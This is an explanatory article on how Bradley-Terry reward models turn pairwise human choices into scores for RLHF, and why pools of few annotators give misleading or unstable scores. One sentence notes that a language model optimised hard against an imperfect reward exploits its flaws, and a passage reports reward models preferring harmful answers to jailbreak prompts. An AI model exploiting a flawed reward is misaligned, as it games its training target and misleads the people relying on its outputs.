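# Bradley-Terry reward models fitted to very few annotators

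## How pairwise choices become a reward score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the higher the better. Developers of language models fit it to people's choices, then use the number as the target when they train the language model itself. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The choices nearly always have the same form: a person, the annotator, sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. One such pick is a comparison. The annotators behind one dataset make up its annotator pool, which may hold tens of thousands of people or only three. The target population is the group whose preferences the score ought to represent, and it is usually much larger than the pool. (Sometimes the target is a written standard instead.)

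Developers convert choices into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula first used to rate chess players. It turns wins and losses into positions on a common scale. It also relies on assumptions about the people choosing, which matter most when there are few of them.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error towards a numerical reward, but for many tasks nobody can write that reward down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. They instead showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. They found that people could compare clips more easily than score them in some domains, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning.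 An annotator needed three to five seconds for a typical pair, and about an hour of one person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

Pairwise choices also help when there are many annotators, because one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose pairwise votes in *Chatbot Arena* because they could not hold a large public to one grading rubric. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert adds that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. He says almost everyone in the field now trains on pairwise choices.

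Training then runs in three steps, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes for summaries of Reddit posts. The developers sample several responses and collect comparisons between them, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and then adjust the language model with a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) so that its responses earn higher scores. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same method for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. They added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a model optimised hard enough against an imperfect score will exploit the score's flaws. Their last step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. In that step the reward model takes the place of the environment in ordinary reinforcement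 learning, as Lambert puts it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and the language model is trained towards whatever the annotators' choices put into the score.

### The formula and a fit by hand

Write r(y) for the score of response y to some prompt. The Bradley-Terry model is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference r(y) − r(y′) is the reward gap. An annotator has a 50% chance of picking y over y′ when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3. The gap equals the logarithm of the odds that the annotator picks y.

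To fit the model, take each comparison k, with its winner w and its loser l, and add up

log L = Σ ln σ(r(w_k) − r(l_k)).

This sum is the log-likelihood, and the best-fitting scores maximize it. For a reward model, r is a network with many weights, which training adjusts to increase the same sum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this is the ordinary loss of a two-class classifier, with "preferred" as one of the classes.

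Two responses are few enough to fit by hand. Suppose annotators compare A with B 100 times and A wins 70. With d for the reward gap, the log-likelihood is

70 ln σ(d) + 30 ln(1 − σ(d)).

If annotators prefer one response to another in 70 of 100 comparisons, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward gap d is 70 − 100σ(d). The slope is zero when σ(d) = 0.7, so the estimated gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the 100 comparisons are independent, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1/√(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.22.

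If A had won all 100 comparisons, no finite score gap would fit best, because the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives the general condition for finite scores: however the responses are divided into two groups, each group must contain a response that has beaten one in the other. Small annotator pools can easily fail this condition. If three annotators each judge a pair once and agree, the data for that pair alone put no upper limit on the gap.

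Adding 5 to both scores leaves r(y) − r(y′) unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the likelihood stay the same. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between rewards. In RLHF the added constant can differ between prompts, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. Practitioners choose the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that responses written by their annotators averaged 0, while Chiang and colleagues set the score of the first language model on their list to 0.

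The gap between two reward scores reflects both how much better one response is and how consistently people choose it. A gap of 0.85 means only that annotators chose response A over response B 70 times in 100. If they took more care and chose A 90 times in 100, the gap would rise to 2.20, even though neither response had changed.

Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry formula in the late 1920s for chess tournaments. At about the same time, the psychologist Louis Thurstone developed a similar model that uses the normal curve instead of the logistic curve. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952. In 1959, Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that, roughly, the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. Some authors add his name to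 the model for that reason.

### Scores for a list and scores for anything

The term "Bradley-Terry scores" refers to two different things. One is a table with a score for each member of a fixed list. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site had collected over 3 million votes by 2025. The scores belong to the language models, each of which appears in a great many comparisons.

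A reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, including ones the language model has yet to write. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this use of Bradley-Terry with ranking models on a leaderboard. The leaderboard it examines had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a response is typically compared with only one other response, once, so its record is a single win or loss, and N responses come with N/2 comparisons. This is too few to estimate a separate score for each response, which takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons when pairs are chosen at random.

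A reward model uses a neural network to compute a response's score from its text, a task for which statisticians used simple linear formulas in the 1970s. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) write the model as the same logistic formula with one shared function r in place of the separate entries. Comparisons involving one response then also inform the scores of similar responses, which lets the model score a new one. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the error in the predicted choice probabilities shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows.

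Sharing evidence across prompts also spreads the annotators' habits. If three annotators all like short answers, their preference moves a few entries up or down on a leaderboard, but in a reward model it can raise the score of every short answer to every prompt. The fit would not reveal this bias because, as *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) observes, Bradley-Terry scores can represent a consistent preference perfectly.

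### What the model assumes about the annotators

The first assumption is that a single scale applies to everyone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states formally that one reward function exists that gives the choice probabilities for every prompt and every pair of responses. This function does not take the annotator as an input. In a pool of three people, all three would therefore have the same reward gap on every item (a prompt with its pair of responses), so it would not matter which of them judged it.

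Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* takes as its basic case one observer who judges the same pair repeatedly and whose answers vary from one occasion to the next. To pool judgments from a group in which each person judges each pair once, Thurstone needed an extra assumption, which he thought safe "if the group is not split in some curious way". If the group is split, the fitted score blends the different gaps that people see between the items into one number.

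A single scale also can't represent circular preferences, where people on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the score gaps add up (0.85 + 0.41), so under the model A must beat C 78% of the time.

The model also assumes that the noise in a choice depends only on the reward gap between the two responses. Two pairs with the same gap should have the same share of choices for the lower-reward response, whether the responses are two lines long or two pages. The three annotators in the pool would also have to be equally careful, and stay that way from the first comparison of the day to the last.

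Christiano and colleagues doubted this even for their short clips. They assumed a 10% chance that an annotator responds at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. With this correction, 70 wins in 100 imply a score gap of 0.96 instead of 0.85. Uneven attention does more damage. Suppose the true gaps are 1 between A and B and 1 between B and C, and therefore 2 between A and C. If annotators attend half as closely to the last pair, its log odds halve to 1. All three gaps then appear to be 1, which is impossible because the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives the general test, which is that log odds fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly only if they sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Attention that varies between comparisons generally breaks this rule. Developers fit the model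 anyway and get the scores that come closest to matching the data.

Finally, the comparisons have to be independent given the scores. The log-likelihood above adds one term per comparison, so each one counts as new evidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes this assumption as "no annotator effects". Under it, 3,000 comparisons from the pool of three would be worth as much as 3,000 from 3,000 different people.

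Sun and colleagues give the conditions under which this is true. In the usual interpretation, an annotator is drawn at random from a population, and their choice reflects the shared scores plus a personal deviation. The deviations must follow the logistic curve and be independent from one item to the next. An annotator who always leans towards polite answers violates independence, because the same lean affects many comparisons. The standard error of 0.22 in the worked example would then be too small.

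Ouyang and colleagues found a milder form of dependence. Their annotators ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt at once, and each ranking yielded many comparisons that were, in their words, "very correlated". When they shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Keeping each prompt's comparisons together in training stopped the overfitting, but did not address the dependence between comparisons made by the same annotator.

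### Comparisons, items and annotators

The size of a preference dataset can be measured in at least three ways: by the number of comparisons, items or annotators. If three annotators judge the same 1,000 items, the dataset has 3,000 comparisons but only 1,000 items. If each annotator judges a different 1,000 items, the dataset still has 3,000 comparisons, but it now has 3,000 items. The second design covers more prompts and responses, but it cannot show where annotators disagree because no two of them judge the same item.

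A reward model can be trained on many comparisons from few people, as InstructGPT's was. Its training set held about 33,000 prompts, each with four to nine ranked responses. Ranking four responses gives 6 comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the total must be between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. A team of about 40 contractors supplied the comparisons and demonstrations and did most of the evaluation.

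Chiang and colleagues published a table of preference datasets that counts conversations and people separately. The last column below divides conversations by people, and this average can hide a few annotators who contributed far more than the rest.

| Dataset | Size | People | Size per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT reward-model data (Ouyang and colleagues) | about 33,000 prompts | about 40 | about 825 prompts |
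| Anthropic HH (Chiang and colleagues) | 338,704 conversations | 143 | about 2,370 conversations |
| OpenAssistant (Chiang and colleagues) | 66,497 conversations | 13,500 | about 5 conversations |
| Chatbot Arena, January 2024 (Chiang and colleagues) | 243,329 conversations | 90,051 | about 2.7 conversations |

Anthropic's dataset has the most conversations of the last three but by far the fewest annotators, one for every 630 on Chatbot Arena. Its 338,704 conversations are a lot of evidence about what those 143 people prefer, but a claim about what people in general prefer depends first on the number of annotators. Ouyang and colleagues were careful to describe their method as aligning the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own annotators and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

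## What one score means when annotators disagree

Any group of annotators will disagree about some responses. If a developer could collect unlimited comparisons from a fixed pool of annotators, random errors in their choices would cancel out and the reward model's fitted scores would settle on definite values. If the annotators' reward gaps differ, those values are a kind of average, though probably not the one most people would expect.

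### The fit averages choices, not rewards

Suppose three annotators each compare responses A and B many times. One strongly prefers A, and the other two mildly prefer B. Each annotator's choices, taken alone, follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

| Annotator | Reward gap, A minus B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 0.953 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.269 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.269 |
| Average | +0.33 | 0.497 |

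If all three annotators contribute the same number of comparisons, A wins 49.7% of them. The fitted gap is the log odds of that share, ln(0.497/0.503), or −0.01. The mean gap favours A by a third of a point, yet the reward model scores B very slightly higher.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens towards 0 and 1. An annotator with a gap of +3 already picks A 95% of the time, so a stronger preference can raise that rate only slightly. If annotator 1's gap were 30, the mean gap would be 9.33, but the fitted gap would still be only 0.05. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, write the pooled choice probability as the average of σ(gap) over people. For a reward model to recover the average reward, that probability would have to equal σ(average gap), which it generally doesn't when people differ.

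One of their examples happens to have the same three gaps. One type of reader gives short summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. A second type gives long summaries 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. A third type slightly prefers medium summaries, giving them 1 and the others 0. The mean reward is 1.33 for short and long summaries and 1 for medium ones. The reward for short summaries minus the reward for medium ones is +3, −1 and −1 for the three types, so the fit ranks medium first, by 0.01, although no type strongly favours it.

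If a second +3 annotator replaces one of the −1 annotators, A wins 72.5% of the comparisons and the fitted gap is +0.97. Each fit is exactly right for its own pool, and more comparisons from the same people would not bring the two fits closer together.

### Disagreement looks like noise

Three nearly indifferent annotators, each with a gap of −0.01, would also choose A 49.7% of the time. This pool and the one in the table are indistinguishable in a dataset that does not record who made each choice. Similarly, 70 wins for A in 100 comparisons could reflect variation within annotators, if each picks A 70% of the time, or between them, if 70% always pick A and 30% always pick B.

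A Bradley-Terry fit treats both disagreement between annotators and inconsistency within one annotator as noise around a single shared reward gap. Two annotators who firmly prefer opposite responses can therefore produce the same fitted gap as two who are unsure.

No method can recover the mean gap from anonymous comparisons alone, because the two pools above would produce the same data but have mean gaps of +0.33 and −0.01. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that for any algorithm there is some population whose mean rewards it ranks wrongly, even with unlimited comparisons. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the error can be arbitrarily large even with only two annotators and two responses.

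More information about the annotators is needed. Shirali and colleagues derive an approximate correction for datasets that pair each comparison with another by the same person. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) models a shared consensus, how sharply each judge responds to it, and how each judge departs from it. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) infers how strongly people feel from how long they take to choose.

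### Three responses without a common scale

With two responses, there is always a score gap that exactly matches the share of pooled choices favoring one over the other. With three responses, A, B and C, the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, so the scores may not be able to match all three pairwise shares.

Suppose annotator 1 ranks three responses A, B, C, annotator 2 ranks them B, C, A, and annotator 3 ranks them C, A, B, and each always chooses according to their own ranking. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses these same rankings to show that individuals with consistent preferences can form a group whose preferences are circular.

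The log odds are ln 2 on each pair, so they sum to 2.08 around the loop, but the sum must be 0 to pass the test in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. If the developer compares all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C equal scores and predicts one half for every pair, although the true share is two thirds. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the annotators were indifferent, even though none of them is.

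If three annotators each ranked three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) would produce a cycle like this. The chance grows with the number of responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least three annotators and under its assumptions about how rankings vary, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as responses are added. Real annotators share many preferences and usually see few responses to a prompt, so this result is a poor guide to how common cycles are in practice.

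The Bradley-Terry model can fail without any cycle. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a pool consists of two equally large groups, with these rewards for three responses:

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The pooled log odds are −0.01 for X against Y and 0.08 for Y against Z. On a single scale, the log odds for X against Z should be their sum, 0.07, but the pooled choices give 0.30. The majority preferences are still consistent, ranking Y first, then X, then Z. Shirali and colleagues call such a problem unrealisable, meaning that a Bradley-Terry model can describe each person exactly but no Bradley-Terry model can describe the pool.

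The fit instead returns the closest available approximation. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that it minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, between the pool's choice probabilities and the model's. This divergence is an average over pairs, weighted by how often annotators compare each one. In the three-person cycle, the best achievable loss per comparison is 0.637, but the Bradley-Terry fit stays at 0.693, the loss from predicting 50% for every pair.

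### Borda count and hidden context

Scores that fit badly still have a definite meaning. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that these scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule. In this setting, a response's Borda count is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative.

The proof is short. Let D(z) be the share of the candidate responses that are z. The slope of the expected log-likelihood with respect to the score r(y) is proportional to

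Σ D(z) [P(y preferred to z) − σ(r(y) − r(z))],

with the sum running over all candidates z. At the best fit the slope is zero, so each response's actual average win rate equals the one its score predicts. The predicted rate rises with r(y), and every response faces the same mix of opponents. The response with the higher win rate must therefore have the higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the identity behind this proof back to Zermelo.

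The result covers only how responses are ranked. It assumes unlimited data and a separate, unconstrained score for each response, which a neural network only approximates. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives a version for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The chapter describes the resulting weights as proportional to Borda scores, a stronger claim than the proof supports. It also warns that the effective Borda score depends on who judges which pairs, and in a pool of three, one annotator may have judged most of the comparisons on a given topic.

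Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. The day of the week could be another example. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% choose other content and 20% choose the grant information, the fitted score for the grant information is 1.39 lower than for the other content, however much the grants matter to the 20%.

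They also ran a test on real data from the Anthropic HH dataset. Half the comparisons recorded which response was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful, but a reward model trained on both halves isn't given the question each annotator was answering. On jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into a harmful answer, the reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time. The rate was 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the one trained on both.

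The researchers then trained models that give each response a distribution of scores instead of one number. When they ranked responses by the low end of that distribution, the rate fell to 13.4% for their better version, while accuracy on helpfulness dropped by two points. The hidden context here was the labelling instruction. Differences of taste between annotators may be less sharp, so this result is only indirect evidence about them.

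Borda count also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate their preferences, and in a small pool, exaggerating moves the fitted scores in their favor. In the first example, annotator 2 chooses B 73% of the time. If they always chose B, the fitted gap would move from −0.01 to −0.38.

Many developers take a majority vote on each item before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the same example, a vote among the three annotators on each occasion would raise B's share from 50.3% to 55.3%.

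### The score depends on what else was compared

A response's average win rate depends on its opponents. In the example with X, Y and Z, suppose X and Y are equally common among the candidates. The fit ranks Y above X when Z makes up 2% of the candidates, but X above Y when Z makes up 4%. The annotators and their preferences are the same in both cases, and more data would not remove this dependence on Z's share.

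Munos and colleagues prove the general result that sampling the same responses in different proportions changes some of the fitted gaps, unless the best Bradley-Terry fit matches the pool's preferences exactly. The responses usually come from the language model being trained, which changes from one round to the next, so developers may have to retrain the reward model even when the annotators stay the same.

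Near-duplicates have the same effect. In the three-person cycle, A, B and C tie, and C beats A by two to one. Adding a paraphrase of A that all three annotators regard as equivalent to A doubles the number of comparisons C wins by that margin. C's average win rate rises to 0.54, A's stays at 0.50 and B's falls to 0.46. The paraphrase adds no information about anyone's preferences, but it changes the fitted scores, putting C 0.17 above A and A 0.17 above B.

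Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy barely changes the rewards. They prove that the standard fit, with a small penalty on large scores, is not robust in this sense. In their example, a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Romance had the highest average reward until the researchers added near-copies to the dataset, and then art did. They designed the example to show the problem and make no claim about how often it occurs in real datasets.

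Their remedy gives less weight to responses that have close neighbours, and it kept the rewards nearly constant in the Paris test. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that a different reweighting of the Bradley-Terry loss makes the scores respect unanimous preferences and consistent majorities.

Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in survey data. They used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, though it was only the second or third preference of each group, while the average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative changed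 the Borda winner. The researchers selected the question and inferred the rewards from a choice model, so the example shows that realistic preferences can produce the effect, but not how often they do.

### When an average is the right target

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) argues that when preferences differ enough, Bradley-Terry scores on Chatbot Arena "need not represent what people want in any meaningful way". The Borda result suggests that this claim is too strong, because an average win rate has a clear meaning for the pool, provided the developer can say which alternatives it covers.

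The pooled choice probability may be what the developer wants, because it gives every annotator one vote. The mean reward gives more influence to people with larger gaps between their rewards, who may only be choosing more consistently. Shirali and colleagues prefer the mean reward because they prove that only a weighted average of people's rewards gives a ranking that stays the same for every set of rewards consistent with the choices. Equal weights are then the natural option. Their argument is convincing if a gap of 3 means the same for two different people, but comparisons alone cannot establish that.

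Halpern and colleagues say Borda count favours a response that is broadly acceptable, even if another has more devoted supporters. Critics object that this rewards blandness, but for a summary that thousands of people will read, a medium length that nobody minds may be a sensible choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

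They also give conditions under which the choice of average does not affect the ranking. Suppose each person's reward for a response is the mean reward plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, the fitted scores rank responses by mean reward, except under some unusual distributions. The distribution is not the same when some responses divide people more than other responses do, as the short summaries did.

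When annotators broadly agree, the misfit is also small. The pooled choice probability differs from σ(mean gap) by approximately half the between-annotator variance of the gap times the second derivative of the logistic function at the mean gap. For example, if three annotators have gaps of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the mean gap is 1 and the fitted gap is 0.96.

Another objection is that a prompt can have several acceptable answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge responses to 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects. Three participants judged each prompt, marking each of its three responses as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by at least two participants. The researchers argue that training towards a single winner discards answers that are valid from another cultural point of view.

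The 79% figure may show only that the participants were lenient. They accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and if every rating had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted responses. The case for distinct cultural views therefore rests on the participants' written reasons. The study also collected no pairwise choices and trained no reward model, and a Bradley-Terry model can give two acceptable responses nearly equal scores.

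Whether the model keeps producing both responses then depends on how hard the developer optimises. In the formula Halpern and colleagues give for an ideal optimiser with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, a reward gap d multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(d/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. If λ = 0.1, the fitted gap of −0.01 from the first pool of three annotators lowers the odds of A by about 12%. The gap of +0.97 from the pool with one annotator replaced multiplies them by about 16,000.

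## Why more comparisons do not replace more annotators

In the last example, replacing one annotator in a pool of three moved the fitted reward gap from −0.01 to +0.97. A developer usually has only one pool and must use it to estimate how much another pool's scores might differ. The number of comparisons is a poor guide to that difference, because a person's thousandth choice mostly adds evidence about that person. If the annotators are few and consistent, more comparisons may not even stabilize the scores fitted to that pool.

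### A consistent annotator and infinite scores

Suppose one annotator ranks A over B over C and always chooses accordingly. Write d₁ for the gap between A and B, and d₂ for the gap between B and C. If the annotator judges each pair k times, the log-likelihood is

k [ln σ(d₁) + ln σ(d₂) + ln σ(d₁ + d₂)].

As with the 100 straight wins earlier, no finite gaps reach the maximum. The bracket is −0.75 when both gaps are 1 and −0.013 when both are 5, and it approaches 0 as they grow. Asking the same annotator again only increases k, so the best-fitting gaps are still infinite.

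Statisticians call this separation. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, turn the two-group condition given earlier into a test on a diagram. Each response is a dot, and an arrow runs from one response to another if the first has beaten the second at least once. The best-fitting scores are all finite exactly when every response can be reached from every other by following the arrows. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) traces this condition to work by Ford in 1957. The consistent annotator's comparisons fail the condition because no arrow leads back up from C.

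A second annotator who ranks B, A, C makes the gap between A and B finite, because each has now beaten the other. The gap is 0 if both annotators judge equally often. C still never wins, so the fitted probability of choosing A or B over C is 1. If a third annotator ranks C, A, B, every gap becomes finite, and the fit puts A 0.47 above B and B 0.47 above C. Adding the third annotator reduces the gap between A and C from infinity to 0.94, which no number of extra comparisons from the first two could have done.

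A developer cannot guarantee finite scores through the choice of pairs alone. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that a chain of comparisons linking all the responses does not guarantee them, and that one can check Ford's condition only after seeing which responses won.

Once the scores are finite, their precision depends on how the comparisons link the responses. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds the error in a reward gap partly by the "effective resistance" between the two responses, which is calculated by treating each comparison as a resistor joining the pair compared. If annotators compare A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times, and the results are close to even, each of those gaps has a standard error of 0.20. The gap between A and C, which nobody compared directly, has a standard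 error of 0.28. The rest of the bound depends on how well connected the whole set of responses is, and neither part depends on how many people made the comparisons.

Sun and colleagues warn that the classical theory does not apply directly to a reward model, where one network scores every response to every prompt. Something close to separation can still occur, because a response typically appears in only one comparison, so a large enough network can score every winner in the training data above its loser. Multiplying all the scores by a number above 1 then always raises the likelihood, which approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the scores can grow without limit. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a common failure of this kind, in which the predicted preference probabilities converge to 1.

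Developers can keep the scores finite by early stopping, or ending training before the fit converges. The gap then depends on how long they train. If a gap d starts at 0 and follows the slope of ln σ(d), it satisfies d + e^d = t + 1, where t is the number of training steps times the step size. The gap is 4.6 at t = 100 and 6.9 at t = 1,000, and it continues to grow by about 2.3 with each tenfold increase in training.

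Regularisation, a penalty on large scores, keeps the score gap d finite even if training runs to convergence. In the earlier case, where three annotators each judge a pair once and agree, maximising 3 ln σ(d) − (κ/2)d² gives a gap of 0.88 when the penalty weight κ is 1, 2.43 when it is 0.1 and 4.25 when it is 0.01. These gaps all come from the same three votes, so the developer's choice of κ largely determines the result.

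Other remedies work in a similar way. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) lists a penalised likelihood and a bias correction for players who win every match. *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package* (Mattos and Ramos, 2021) gives each score a normal prior centred on 0. These methods produce usable scores, but they add no evidence about how a fourth person would choose.

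### Two sources of variance

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people prefer the shorter of two responses, a simple quantity that makes the effect of the number of annotators easy to see. Let p_h be this rate for annotator h and μ its mean over the target population. The developer picks m annotators at random, collects n comparisons from each, and estimates μ by the share of all comparisons in which the annotator chose the shorter response.

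The estimate can miss because the chosen annotators differ from the population. Write τ² for the between-annotator variance, which is the variance of p_h from person to person. It can also miss because each annotator's choices vary around that annotator's own rate. One choice by annotator h has variance p_h(1 − p_h), and the average of this over people is the within-annotator variance σ². (This σ² has nothing to do with the logistic function σ(z).)

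One annotator's observed share therefore varies around μ with variance τ² + σ²/n. Averaging over m independent annotators divides this by m:

Variance of the estimate = τ²/m + σ²/(mn).

Extra comparisons from the same people shrink only the second term. Extra people shrink both.

Take 3,000 comparisons with μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.15. If the rates follow a roughly normal curve, about two thirds of people have a rate between 0.35 and 0.65. A single choice by a random person has variance 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, of which τ² accounts for 0.0225 and σ² for the other 0.2275. With three annotators the variance of the estimate is

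0.0225/3 + 0.2275/3,000 = 0.0075 + 0.00008,

and the standard error is 0.087. Differences between the three people account for 99% of the variance. If 300 people make 10 comparisons each, the standard error falls to 0.012.

| Annotators | Comparisons each | Total comparisons | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.087 |
| 3 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.087 |
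| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.091 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.029 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 0.012 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.009 |

Thirty people who answer once do about as well as three people who answer 100 times each.

The usual standard error formula, √(μ(1 − μ)/3,000), gives 0.009 for every design with 3,000 comparisons. It is correct only in the last row, where each comparison comes from a different person. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that the variance is p(1 − p) divided by the number of labels when each label on an item comes from a newly sampled annotator. A developer who applies the formula to three annotators understates the standard error by a factor of more than nine.

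Near an even split, a small change in the rate changes the reward gap, which is the log odds of that rate, by four times as much. A standard error of 0.087 in the rate therefore becomes 0.35 in the gap. The 95% range around a fitted gap of 0 is about ±0.68, whereas the usual formula gives ±0.07.

Even ±0.68 is too narrow, because it assumes τ is known. A developer with three annotators has to estimate τ from three averages. The standard correction uses the t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 4.30. This widens the 95% range for the rate itself from about ±0.17 to ±0.37.

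The formula also assumes that every annotator makes the same number of comparisons. If one of the three makes 80% of them and the others make 10% each, the standard error rises to 0.122, about what 1.5 equally contributing annotators would give. The formula also assumes that each comparison uses a new item. If all three annotators judge the same 1,000 items, differences between the items add error that shrinks only as the number of items grows.

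For a claim about these three people alone, the τ² term disappears and the standard error is 0.009, which the developer can reduce by collecting more comparisons. That standard error is too small for a claim about other people because it omits τ².

Adding annotators doesn't fix every error either, because the derivation assumes they are drawn at random from the target population. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers annotators whose judgments shift under stressful working conditions. If a fraction f of comparisons come from such conditions, and they change the probability of a choice by δ, the average probability moves by fδ, however many annotators take part. With illustrative values of f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50% preference becomes 53% and the fitted gap rises from 0 to 0.12. The paper presents the shift as a hypothesis to test.

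### The effective sample size

The same result can be put as a number of independent comparisons. Let ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²), the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people. This is the intraclass correlation, which here is the correlation between two choices by the same annotator. Rearranging the variance formula gives

τ²/m + σ²/(mn) = [(τ² + σ²)/(mn)] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The first bracket is the variance that mn independent comparisons would have. The second is the design effect, a correction survey statisticians associate with Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of comparisons by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent comparisons that would give the same precision.

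In the example, ρ is 0.0225/0.25 = 0.09. With 1,000 comparisons per annotator, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.09, or about 91, so the 3,000 comparisons from three people are equivalent to about 33 independent ones. As n grows, the effective sample size approaches m/ρ, so these three people could never supply the equivalent of more than 33.3 independent ones.

The 3,000 comparisons would be worth 273 independent ones if the intraclass correlation ρ were 0.01, but only 10 if it were 0.3. This correlation varies by question. Annotators checking arithmetic should mostly agree, which makes τ² small, while annotators judging tone may differ a lot.

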